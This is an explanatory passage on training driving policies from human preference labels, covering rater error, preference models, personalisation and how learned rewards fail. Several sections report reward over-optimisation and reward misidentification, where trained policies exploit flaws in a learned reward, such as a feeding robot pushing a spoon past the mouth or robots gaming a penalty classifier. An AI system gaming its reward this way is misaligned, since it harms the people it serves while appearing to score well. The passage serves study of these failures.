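### Can written rules cover enough?

Written rules will always miss some situations. A rule about pedestrians may not cover a person who has fallen out of a wheelchair, and a rule against crossing a solid line is wrong when a broken-down lorry blocks the lane. Researchers turned to learning from people largely to avoid having to list every rule and exception.

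One reply is that a rule about physical outcomes doesn't need a list of causes. "Always be able to stop within the distance you can see to be clear" covers a child, a sofa and a hanging cable. At 14 m/s, with half a second to react and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs $7 + 16 = 23$ metres to stop. If it can see only 15 metres past a parked van, it has to slow down, even if no rater has seen that street. This rule doesn't handle an oncoming car that swerves across the line, so the car needs other rules too.

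Another reply is that engineers can find and repair gaps in written rules more easily than gaps in a neural reward model. They can read a rule, test it and add an exception for the lorry. A reward model may have the same gap with nothing to show where it is. Both approaches depend on the cameras, so neither can protect a cyclist the cameras don't detect.

The replies are convincing for dangers that engineers can describe by distance, speed and time, which include most collisions, but less so for dangers that depend on what other people intend, such as whether a child at the kerb is about to run into the road. Human judgements remain useful for these dangers, and engineers need a way to collect them without waiting for real incidents.

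### Labelling danger nobody lived through

A person can judge a crash that never happened. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested this with a car-racing game in place of a real road. Their method, DROPJ, has four steps:

1. The program trains a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the next image from the current one and the driver's action. It learned from 600 recorded drives, mostly safe, with some that left the road.
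2. A person drives inside the world model for about five minutes and goes off the road on purpose.
3. The program cuts the drives into short clips and shows them in pairs. The person marks each clip as safe or unsafe, and chooses between them only if both are safe.
4. The car plans by imagining many random sequences of actions in the world model and starting the one with the highest predicted reward.

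The car itself never leaves the track during training, whereas a conventional reinforcement learning method that practised in the actual game spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it drove well. ReQueST, an earlier method that also uses a world model, has a computer construct informative clips while the person waits. This took over three minutes per clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips used for its best model.

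The safety question changes the labels the reward model learns from. If one clip is safe and the other isn't, the safe clip gets a label of 1, meaning everyone should prefer it. If both are safe, the preferred clip gets a label of 0.75. In the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.75 fits best at a reward gap of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, while the fit to a label of 1 keeps improving as the gap grows. Differences in style therefore stay small, while the penalty for danger can keep growing.

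After 500 pairs, the car trained with the safety question spent almost no time on the grass, significantly less than cars trained on plain comparisons. It slowed down for bends and covered less track. Plain comparisons showed no clear safety benefit over labelling individual moments as good, neutral or unsafe. The comparisons took little more work with the safety question, about 66 minutes in total compared with 59 without it.

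In a harder version with potholes and other cars, the person also picked the most serious reason from a menu. Each reason had its own label, so the researchers could set priorities. With a label of 1 for leaving the road and 0.95 for potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Swapping the labels made it avoid potholes, even if that meant driving onto the grass. A label of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$, so the researchers were setting the size of each penalty themselves. Lowering the priority of avoiding other cars made the car hit more potholes too, because collisions pushed it into them.

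Kazantzidis and colleagues needed more answers as they added more kinds of danger. They used 500 pairs with grass alone, 1,000 with potholes added and 1,500 with cars as well. The number rose partly because people had to skip more clips in which the world model had produced nonsense. Even in the simplest version, two people who labelled the same 600 pairs both skipped 172 of them, for reasons including such errors and unclear cases.

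The world model itself needs examples of dangerous situations to predict what follows from them. The researchers suggest recording past failures and staging mild ones, such as having a vehicle stop gently against foam barriers. For a cliff, they would treat being close to the edge as unsafe, so that nobody has to drive over it. These measures work only for known dangers. If no recording includes a hanging cable, for example, the world model won't represent one.

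Simulators with hand-written physics can model collisions without learning them from recordings. Many of the bent paths that Rao and colleagues scored failed, at no risk to anyone. But these simulators contain only the hazards their designers put in, and simulated traffic can differ from real traffic in ways that matter just before a crash.

### Ranking moments by risk

Real crashes are rare, but each record contains many comparisons. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, use them to train a risk score without asking any raters. Ideally the score would be the probability of a crash in the near future, but driving records contain too few crashes to estimate that for every moment. They therefore aim only for the right order, and train the score with the Bradley-Terry loss on three kinds of pairs:

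| Source | More dangerous | Less dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One crash or near-crash | A moment closer to the collision | An earlier moment |
| Different events | A moment from a dangerous encounter | A moment from a normal one |
| Physics | A scene altered to increase the danger, for example by shortening the gap | The scene without that change |

A record with 50 moments gives up to 1,225 pairs from the first source alone. But these pairs all come from one event, so they provide a lot of information about how that danger developed and little about any other. The method also assumes that danger rises steadily towards the collision, which may be wrong if a driver briefly recovers.

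The score gave earlier warnings and fewer false alarms than standard measures in tests on two large collections of everyday driving, 100-Car and SHRP2. One standard measure is the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed. Such measures can fail when a driver brakes or swerves. The result also held on data unlike the training data.

A warning system only needs scores that put situations in the right order of risk, because an engineer can pick a threshold, count the false alarms and adjust it. A car that plans with the score also needs the probability of a crash. A rise from 2 to 3 could mean that the risk goes from one in a million to one in 100,000, or to one in a thousand. To find out which, someone would have to compare the scores with how often crashes followed, and that requires a great deal of driving.

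Even a score that only ranks moments by risk could improve the choice of scenes for human raters. Suppose the riskiest 0.1% of a fleet's recordings contained half of its long-tail scenes. Then 15% of that group would be long-tail, so labelling 500 scenes from it would cover about 75 long-tail scenes, while labelling 500 random scenes would probably cover none. The score could also help find dangers outside Waymo's eleven categories if they resemble the lead-up to recorded crashes, but a cable might get a low score if no car has hit one yet.

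## What do rater error and disagreement cost?

Suppose two people watch the same two clips of a car passing a cyclist and choose differently. One of them may have pressed the wrong button. Both may have answered carefully, but by a standard that the training formula doesn't account for, such as how good the car's decision was rather than how the clip turned out. Or they may want different things from a car. Collecting more answers from the same people averages out accidental errors, but it doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how people choose or reconcile people who want different things.

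### The price of random mistakes

Suppose a careful rater would prefer the wide pass with probability $p$, and a slip reverses any answer with probability $q$. The recorded answer then favours the wide pass with probability

$$p' = (1-q)\,p + q\,(1-p) = q + (1-2q)\,p$$

If two candidate rewards predict values of $p$ that are $\Delta$ apart, the recorded answers differ by only $(1-2q)\Delta$. For a close question, the standard error after $n$ answers is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ whatever $q$ is. To tell the two rewards apart as reliably as before, the standard error has to shrink by the factor $1-2q$, so the number of labels has to grow by

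$$\frac{1}{(1-2q)^2}$$

| Error rate $q$ | Labels needed, compared with no errors | What 1,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 640 |
| 25% | 4 times | 250 |
| 40% | 25 times | 40 |
| 50% | No number is enough | 0 |

Rater error increases the number of labels needed more for one-sided questions, and questions about crashes are the most one-sided. If careful raters would choose the wide pass 98% of the time, a 10% error rate multiplies the labels needed by about 8, compared with 1.6 for an evenly split question, because mistaken votes for the close pass outnumber the few genuine ones.

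Extra labels also help less if the reward model ignores rater errors. With 10% errors, a plain Bradley-Terry fit turns a true reward gap of 2 into 1.4 and a gap of 4 into 2.0. The order stays right, but large gaps shrink most, so the difference between a good pass and a dangerous one starts to look like a difference in style. More data makes these estimates more precise but doesn't correct them. One remedy is to allow for random answers in the model, as Christiano and colleagues did.

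### How far raters of driving agree

An engineer can estimate how many extra labels rater error requires without knowing the right answers. If a question has a right answer and two raters each err independently with probability $q$, they disagree when exactly one of them errs, which has probability $D = 2q(1-q)$. Since $(1-2q)^2 = 1-2D$, rater error multiplies the number of labels needed by $1/(1-2D)$. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites disagreement of 23% to 37% between annotators and researchers in well-known language-model projects. If all of this disagreement were random error, these projects would need between 1.9 and 3.8 times as many labels.

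Driving studies more often report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For a question with two equally common answers, kappa equals $1-2D$, so the factor is one divided by kappa. *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025) reports kappa for people labelling images of road scenes, and *Annotation of Car Trajectories based on Driving Patterns* (2017) reports it for people marking up recorded drives.

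| What people judged | Kappa | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a stop sign | 0.93 | 1.1 |
| How dense the traffic is | 0.69 | 1.5 |
| How good the visibility is | 0.33 | 3.1 |
| Driving patterns in a trajectory | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| The same, after merging annotations | about 0.60 | 1.7 |

The factors are rough because the formula fits only two-way questions with evenly split answers, but the pattern is plausible. People agree much more about objects than about visibility at a junction, which strongly affects whether a manoeuvre is safe. The improvement in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because merging annotations makes them more alike whether or not it makes them more accurate.

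*DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset of driving styles, reports how often a person agreed with a program's labels, rather than with another person. An auditor checked 240 automatic labels against one-minute videos and agreed with 93% of them. Agreement was lowest, at 84%, on whether a car keeps a large gap to the one ahead, excluding cases where the auditor was unsure. Including those cases, the auditor confirmed 21 of the 30 large-gap labels, or 70%.

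In *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of difficult driving scenes, a second expert reviews labels that a first expert has already corrected. The paper states that its figures do not measure independent agreement between annotators. A reviewer who has seen someone else's answer is more likely to agree with it. None of these numbers shows how often two people who compare the same two trajectories separately prefer the same one, which an engineer needs to know to budget for labels.

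### Repeats, skips and better raters

Zhuang and colleagues' raters needed about 10 hours for 2,000 comparisons. If a quarter of their answers had been mistakes, the 2,000 answers would have been equivalent to 500 error-free ones, and the raters would have needed about 40 hours to give the equivalent of 2,000 error-free answers.

Raters save more time by answering three different questions once each than by all answering the same question and keeping the majority answer. If each rater is wrong 25% of the time, the majority answer is wrong 16% of the time and is worth 0.47 of an error-free label, while single answers to three different questions are worth 0.75 in total. Repeating questions makes more sense when scenes are scarcer than raters, as long-tail scenes are, because a second and third opinion nearly double what the engineer learns from each scene. It is also the only way to measure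 $D$, the rate at which raters disagree. If they disagree on about a quarter of questions, 290 repeated questions are enough to estimate $D$ to within 5 percentage points.

Letting raters skip questions can save more effort. Suppose raters answer wrongly 5% of the time on 80 questions and 45% of the time on 20 hard ones. All 100 answers together are worth about 55 error-free labels. If raters skip the hard questions, the remaining 80 answers are worth about 65, and the raters finish sooner. The interface should still have separate options for "these are equally good" and "I can't tell", because the first indicates a reward gap near zero, while the second may only mean that the video was unclear.

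However, the scenes people skip are not a random sample. *nuReasoning* removes cases that stay ambiguous after review. *DriveJudge* (2026) tests automatic driving scores on trajectory pairs that GPT-4 labelled and people verified. It also removes pairs without a clear preference, which leaves 862. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out ambiguous scenes that a car would still have to handle on the road.

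Choosing who answers is another possible saving. Freedman and colleagues give each rater a cost and a rationality $\beta$, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))\big)$$

A rater with $\beta = 0$ answers at random. When two passes are nearly tied, the information in an answer grows with $\beta^2$, so one answer from an expert with $\beta = 3$ is as informative as nine from novices with $\beta = 1$, and is worth up to nine times the price. When one pass is clearly better, a novice's answer can be more informative than an expert's. With a gap of 2 points, 88% of novices and 99.8% of experts choose the better pass. Because the experts almost all agree, their answers reveal little about the size of the gap. A novice's answer is almost five times as informative about it, provided the novices' mistakes follow the formula.

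Freedman and colleagues' program chooses at each step whether to act on its current estimates or ask a rater a question, and it chooses which rater to ask. It looks several steps ahead by simulating possible answers. It did better than methods that ask questions for a fixed period and then stop, and than a version that chose when to ask but not whom. Freedman and colleagues tested it on recommending research papers and evaluating vaccines, with rewards simple enough to calculate the probabilities exactly. Nobody knows yet how much it would save with a neural reward model for driving. It also assumes that all the raters want the same thing and differ only in how reliably they express it.

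### When people judge the decision, not the points

The usual formula assumes that people compare the rewards collected during each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. (Knox also led the review of published driving rewards.) They propose that people judge how far the behaviour departs from the best available. If $V^*(s)$ is the most reward still obtainable from state $s$, and chance plays no part in what happens next, the *regret* of a clip is

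$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

Regret is the reward the car lost through its choices. The chance that a rater prefers clip $A$ is then $\sigma(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))$, the same logistic curve as before but applied to regret.

Suppose one clip shows a car accelerating towards a cyclist and ends just before an unavoidable collision. In the other, a car starts too close but brakes hard and stops in time.

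| | Accelerating | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Best total possible at the start | 10 | 5 |
| Reward collected in the clip | 2 | −3 |
| Best total possible at the end | −20 | 8 |
| Regret | 28 | 0 |

If people add up the rewards, the accelerating car wins by 5 points and more than 99% of them should prefer it. If they judge by regret, practically everyone should prefer the braking car, which is surely closer to what people would do. Fitting the sum-of-rewards model to answers that favour the braking car may produce a reward function that treats hard braking as good in itself. Another thousand answers of the same kind would reinforce that result.

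The two models agree if nothing is random and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the trip. Waymo's raters compare trajectories that start from the same moment, but a five-second trajectory can still end just before a crash.

Knox and colleagues also prove that the choice of model limits what unlimited data can reveal. If people judge by regret and answer every possible question infinitely often, their answers identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They give three situations in which answers based on summed rewards may not:

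- **People never make mistakes.** Their answers then reveal only the order of the outcomes. As with the crash penalty, the order doesn't settle which risks are worth taking.
- **Trips can differ in length.** A car that loses a point every second hurries to its destination. Add two points to every second and it does best by never arriving. Comparisons between clips of equal length come out the same under both rewards.
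- **Each clip lasts one step.** The answers don't show how much people value later rewards against immediate ones.

To collect preferences from people, the researchers built a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. They taught online workers the rules and showed each one 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, including any who preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted held-out answers with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the actual answers a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, so the regret model predicted better than the summed-reward model but was still weak.

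The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving of the van more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the summed-reward model. Without that batch, it produced policies worse than moving at random.

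Regret is much harder to calculate for a car than for a van on a grid, because each candidate reward needs its own estimate of the best possible future from each state. Knox and colleagues approximate that estimate with a library of ready-made policies, using whichever does best under the candidate reward. The model also depends on raters recognising good driving, which they may fail to do in the unusual scenes where labels are most valuable.

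Engineers can train raters to judge clips the way a preference model assumes, rather than change the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught some participants to judge clips by summed reward and others by regret. The training made their answers significantly more likely under the model they had been taught. But fitting a reward to the answers of people trained on summed reward, using that same model, gave comparatively poor results. Training people to follow a model doesn't help much if the model discards information the engineer needs. Participants also practised on a task with a known reward, which driving doesn't have. A modest version for driving would be to ask raters "which car made the better decision?" instead of "which clip do you prefer?"

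### When people want different things

Suppose half of all passengers gain a point for each extra metre per second and the other half lose one. When they compare two drives that differ by 2 m/s, 88% of the first group choose the faster drive and 88% of the second choose the slower. The pooled answers split evenly, so the fitted weight on speed is zero even though every passenger cares about speed. Collecting more answers wouldn't change this. When the groups are uneven, a large enough majority of the labels decides the whole ranking, a danger Lin and Brown describe.

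An engineer can distinguish disagreement between passengers from random error by repeating questions and recording who answered. In the example, a passenger asked twice gives the same answer 79% of the time, but two passengers picked at random agree 50% of the time. If random error were the only problem, the two rates would be equal.

One response is to train a separate policy for each style. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a method called TrajHF to do this for "aggressive" driving, with data from the carmaker Li Auto. They found labelling drives by hand inefficient, so they used moments when drivers had taken over from the car, sorted into six classes such as "too conservative". These helped them find 4,489 clips, and they trained on 3,835. People supplied examples of a style rather than comparisons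 between trajectories. The policy sampled eight trajectories at a time, and GRPO rewarded those closest to what the human driver did.

Five professional annotators then judged 199 clips without knowing which model had produced which trajectory. They rated the adjusted policy at least as aggressive as the original in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for ordinary imitation of the same clips. They found the original better suited to the style in the remaining 25% and 35% of cases, respectively. Ties counted as successes, so a policy identical to the original would have scored 100%. The researchers had also picked clips where the original model missed the style badly. They averaged the five scores and did not publish how often the annotators agreed.

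*Drive My Way*, by Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), adapts one policy to many people. Thirty drivers each drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and filled in a questionnaire about their background and habits. The program learned to turn each questionnaire into a summary that matched that person's driving, then used GRPO to reward the policy for driving like that person. It was trained on data from 25 of the drivers and tested on the other five.

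The researchers report results for four people, two of them new to the program. Ten evaluators rated how closely the car's driving resembled each person's own, and the averages ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for an earlier method. For each person, a separate program matched the car's driving to the right group of drivers on 10 or 11 of 12 routes. These results are encouraging for imitating a style, but the researchers did not ask the four people whether they would like to be driven that way. Bıyık's evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do suggests that some would not.

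Both methods require a record of whose behaviour they are learning from. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*. Their program turns each trajectory into a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected trajectory's numbers from the preferred one's. If half the crowd likes speed and half dislikes it, the differences along the speed direction average to zero but vary widely. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, detects that variation. A new passenger then answers a few questions, and the program gives more weight to the directions that predict those answers.

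In a simulated highway task, the program learned from 300 anonymous comparisons and then 30 from each new user. At the pace of Zhuang and colleagues' raters, 30 answers would take three to nine minutes. The paper reports no human raters. Each of its three users cares about only one thing:

| What the user cares about | Answers predicted, one pooled reward | Answers predicted, anonymous method | Driving reward, one pooled reward | Driving reward, anonymous method |
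|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 68% | 85% | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| Keeping to the right-hand lane | 77% | 77% | 15.9 | 29.7 |
| Avoiding collisions | 65% | 73% | −6.3 | −20.5 |

Personalisation produced a much worse driver for the user who wanted to avoid collisions, even though the program predicted that user's answers better. The reward is −1 for each time step in collision and the drive lasts 30 steps, so the personalised driver's score of −20.5 means the car was in collision for about two thirds of the drive. Identifying who gave each answer improved the score to −11.0, which was still worse than with the pooled reward. Kalra and colleagues suspect that the data had too few varied examples of avoiding collisions. A method based on the largest variations in a crowd's choices will detect preferences about speed and lane more easily than preferences about a rare danger.

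### Style or acceptable risk

Gentle acceleration, an early lane change and a cruising speed below the limit mostly affect the people in the car, so there is little reason to overrule their preferences. How close the car comes to a cyclist also affects the cyclist, who didn't choose the setting. TrajHF's "aggressive" training covers both kinds of behaviour. In one example, the original policy stays behind people on the road ahead, while the adjusted policy moves into the opposite lane to pass them, close to an oncoming vehicle.

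Drive My Way also lets a passenger ask for aggressive or conservative driving, and the request changes the time to collision that the reward treats as safe. On the Bench2Drive test, the car completed 67.4% of routes successfully when told to be aggressive and 71.6% when told to be conservative. With 220 routes, that gap is only about one standard error. But a real difference would not be surprising, because Wang and colleagues deliberately loosened the safety margin for aggressive driving.

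Labels often mix safety judgements with personal preference. Cai and colleagues told their five participants to intervene when the car's predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted, and to put safety ahead of personal preference. A takeover to avoid a crash looks the same in the data as one made out of impatience unless someone records the reason.

Some settings are a matter of style within part of their range and of risk outside it. A car that follows another at 14 m/s and takes half a second to react needs a gap of at least 7 metres, assuming both can brake equally hard. The passenger can choose between 20 metres and 30. At 5 metres, the car will hit the one in front if that one brakes hard, no matter how many passengers prefer the shorter gap.

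## How can a learned reward be shown to be reliable?

Engineers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which are human judgements not used in training. A policy trained on a reward model that predicts 99% of these correctly can still drive a car into a cyclist. The held-out comparisons show the same kinds of trajectory as the training data, but training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, which may be unlike any of them. Engineers therefore also have to test how the trained policy behaves, and even a perfect record in those tests supports only a modest claim about safety.

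### Right on 99% of pairs

Suppose a car can pass a cyclist along 200 trajectories. The reward model puts 199 of them in the right order but ranks the worst one first, which cuts in too early and hits the bicycle. The model gets only the 199 pairs that include this trajectory wrong, so its accuracy over all 19,900 pairs is exactly 99%, yet a policy that picks the highest-scoring trajectory hits the cyclist every time.

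A test on 500 random pairs would show about five errors, which would look like rater noise. A real test would probably show none, because the labelled trajectories come from a starting policy that hardly ever cuts in like this. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this mismatch, in which engineers train the reward model on the starting policy's data but rely on it in whatever situations the optimised policy reaches.

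Suppose the starting policy hits the cyclist once in 10,000 passes. A collision is truly worth −50 points, but the reward model gives it 8. Every other pass is worth 2, and the model scores those correctly. Training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each trajectory's probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Chance of a collision | KL from the starting policy | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
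|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | 0 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.004 | 2.01 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.19 | 2.23 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 8.5 | 7.65 | −47.0 |

The predicted reward rises with every step down the table while the true reward falls, which is over-optimisation.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that the problem is general. If the reward model's average error on the data is low enough, the trained policy's regret must be low too. But the rarer the bad behaviour, the smaller the error has to be. For any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions on which a reward model achieves that error and still produces a policy with high regret. They show that similar problems remain with a KL penalty. In the example, the model has to overrate the collision by more than 52 points to rank it first. Since the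 collision makes up one trajectory in 10,000, this adds at least 0.0052 points to the average error, so an engineer who could show that the error was smaller would have ruled that ranking out. But a few hundred labels can't establish an average error that small, and 500 trajectories from the starting policy have only a 5% chance of including the collision.

Better coverage doesn't prevent every failure either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case with three situations, which could be waiting at home (0 points), sitting on a slip road (−1) and arriving (say, 10), after which the car starts again at home. If each attempt to leave home succeeds half the time, the best policy averages 2.25 points per step. Suppose raters credit the slip road because it leads to an arrival, and training treats that credit as reward. The slip road then scores 4.5 points more than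 home, and the policy that maximises the learned reward stays there forever, losing a point per step. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons that connect all the situations, so the failure comes from how training interprets the answers.

### Robots that passed the test and failed the task

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same pattern in simulated robots. A program with access to the true reward answered 52,326 comparisons for each task. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

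| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction, and the resulting policy pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*, which occurs when a learned reward has low test error but produces a bad policy.

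More comparisons raised the success rate at feeding from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set, but they hardly helped with scratching. However, the program had compared every possible pair from a small pool of trajectories, so the number of comparisons grew 67-fold while the number of trajectories grew only from 40 to 324. Accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing a reward model. When labels were noisy, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%.

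Missing inputs did even more damage. When the reward model's inputs left out the food, feeding success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A reward model for driving could fail similarly if raters notice a cyclist glancing back but the model's inputs don't include the glance.

In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward but −27 under the true one, while the competent policy scored 124 and 129. These experiments suggest a check for engineers who have no true reward. They can show raters pairs of drives, one from the newly trained policy and one from a good human driver. If raters prefer the human's drive but the reward model scores the policy's much higher, the model is wrong about the behaviour it was just used to train.

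### How far training can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of over-optimisation, using language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the human raters, and smaller ones learned from its answers. In one experiment, a program generated $n$ replies and kept the one that the small model scored highest. With $d$ as the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the true reward followed

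$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its data. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for example, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5 and is back to zero at $d = 5$. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same labels did no better than one, whereas four times as many labels did substantially better.

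Overoptimization also occurs in methods such as DPO, which skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve used to describe overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits the results of these methods well.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) concludes that the KL allowance, which is how far a policy can safely move, should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Leaving out constants, that is 6.9 for 1,000 comparisons and 13.8 for a million. Experiments with up to 300,000 simulated comparisons support the theory for language models, but the theory assumes that the rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve, which makes disasters extremely rare. In the cyclist example, a KL distance of 0.19 was enough to cause a collision on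 4% of passes.

### Limits on change and fresh labels

Engineers can keep the policy closer to the data and collect new labels when it drifts. Both precautions help, but neither is reliable by itself.

A KL penalty limits the average change, so it can still allow a rare event to become much more likely. A stricter method would cap how much more likely training can make each trajectory. With a cap of ten times, the collision would stay below one in 1,000, but a good manoeuvre that began at 1% could rise only to 10%. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, and gave no better true reward at the same KL distance. Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty on behaviour that a classifier flagged as unlike the labelled data. The robots learned to exploit the classifier as well, and did worse than before.

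Labelling new trajectories from the trained policy is an effective way to find its mistakes because it makes them often. In the cyclist example, after training with $\beta = 1$, 100 new trajectories have a 98% chance of including a collision, compared with 1% for 100 from the starting policy. The car has to make these mistakes before anyone can label them, so this stage should be done in a simulator.

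Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of new labels on a small language model, again using a larger model in place of human labellers. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and keeping all the old labels worked much better than keeping only some. However, the gains faded after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In robot tasks, Tien and colleagues added comparisons on ten new trajectories in each of 50 rounds, and the policies still performed poorly despite the reward model's high test accuracy. But Christiano and colleagues had found that fresh comparisons kept their policies from exploiting the reward model, so the benefit seems to depend on the task and on how thoroughly each round retrains the model.

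Engineers can also reweight old labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to examples that the current policy has become more likely to produce, then retrains the reward model. This improved summaries and chatbot replies. In the cyclist example, a labelled collision would get about 390 times its original weight. However, the method can't reweight a collision that isn't in the data.

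### Questions to put to a reward function

Some faults in a reward can be found without any training. Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks, developed for hand-written rewards but also recommended for learned ones. One compares the reward for crashing with the reward for staying parked, and another looks for rewards given to behaviour that only correlates with good driving. A third calculates the crash rate that the reward tolerates. For example, if trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, a reward that accepts one crash for every nine successful trips tolerates a crash every 95 km. If a successful trip earns 10 points, raising that distance to a million kilometres requires a crash penalty of about a million points.

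Further checks look for loopholes, such as a car earning progress points repeatedly by driving in circles, and for outcomes the reward omits or counts twice. The last two checks concern the design process. Repeatedly tuning a reward until one algorithm behaves well can overfit it to that algorithm. An incomplete description is also a warning sign. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully specified its reward and training problem.

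A reward model fitted to five-second clips is harder to check this way. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether a longer trip should score higher, so the engineer has to decide that before using the model to score whole trips.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison of orders into a single score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). People compare pairs of trajectories, and a program checks how the reward function orders the same pairs:

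$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only by the reward function, and $Y$ is the number tied only by the person. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Their driving example assigns 10 points to a successful trip, 0 to a parked car, and −50 to a crash. It also includes a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. The gamble averages 4 points, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, whereas most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, which gives a TAC of $(5 - 1)/6 = 0.67$. Raising the crash penalty to 100 points lowers the gamble's average to −1 and raises the TAC to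 1. But a gamble with a 1% crash risk would still average 8.9 points, so a perfect TAC shows agreement only on the risks tested.

In a game on a four-by-four grid, TAC scores from 12 well-chosen trajectories closely matched those from 1,200. Muslimani and colleagues warn that testing only trajectories from a narrow range of situations can leave misalignment elsewhere undetected. TAC counts every pair equally, so a reward function that orders 99 of 100 pairs correctly scores 0.98 whether the misordered pair consists of two comfortable passes or includes a collision.

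They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between ready-made reward functions for the grid game. The participants picked the one that produced the better policy 65% of the time without TAC and 93% with it. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners a harder task, tuning eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Policies trained on the final rewards reached the landing pad 63% of the time for the six people who saw TAC scores and 20% for the five who didn't. The spread of results among those five implies that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four rewards almost never did, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

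The 2026 study also trains reward models on a smooth version of TAC instead of the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Confident predictions that contradict a rater affect training most under the usual loss but have almost no effect under the smooth version. This keeps raters' careless answers from distorting the reward model, but it could also make training ignore the few comparisons that expose a dangerous blind spot.

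The researchers tested the method in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. They derived 1,429 preferences from lap times, and the resulting policy averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, compared with 277.7 for the usual loss and 276.0 for the researchers' default reward. They then made 118 preferences for "aggressive" or "timid" racing from measures such as collisions and overtaking attempts. The aggressive preferences favoured drives with more collisions, and the learned penalty for collisions fell almost to zero. For timid driving, the penalty rose to nearly five times the default. The method captured both styles, so agreement with labels can't be the safety test, because a reward that perfectly matches reckless labels will encourage reckless driving.

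### Testing on dangers the training left out

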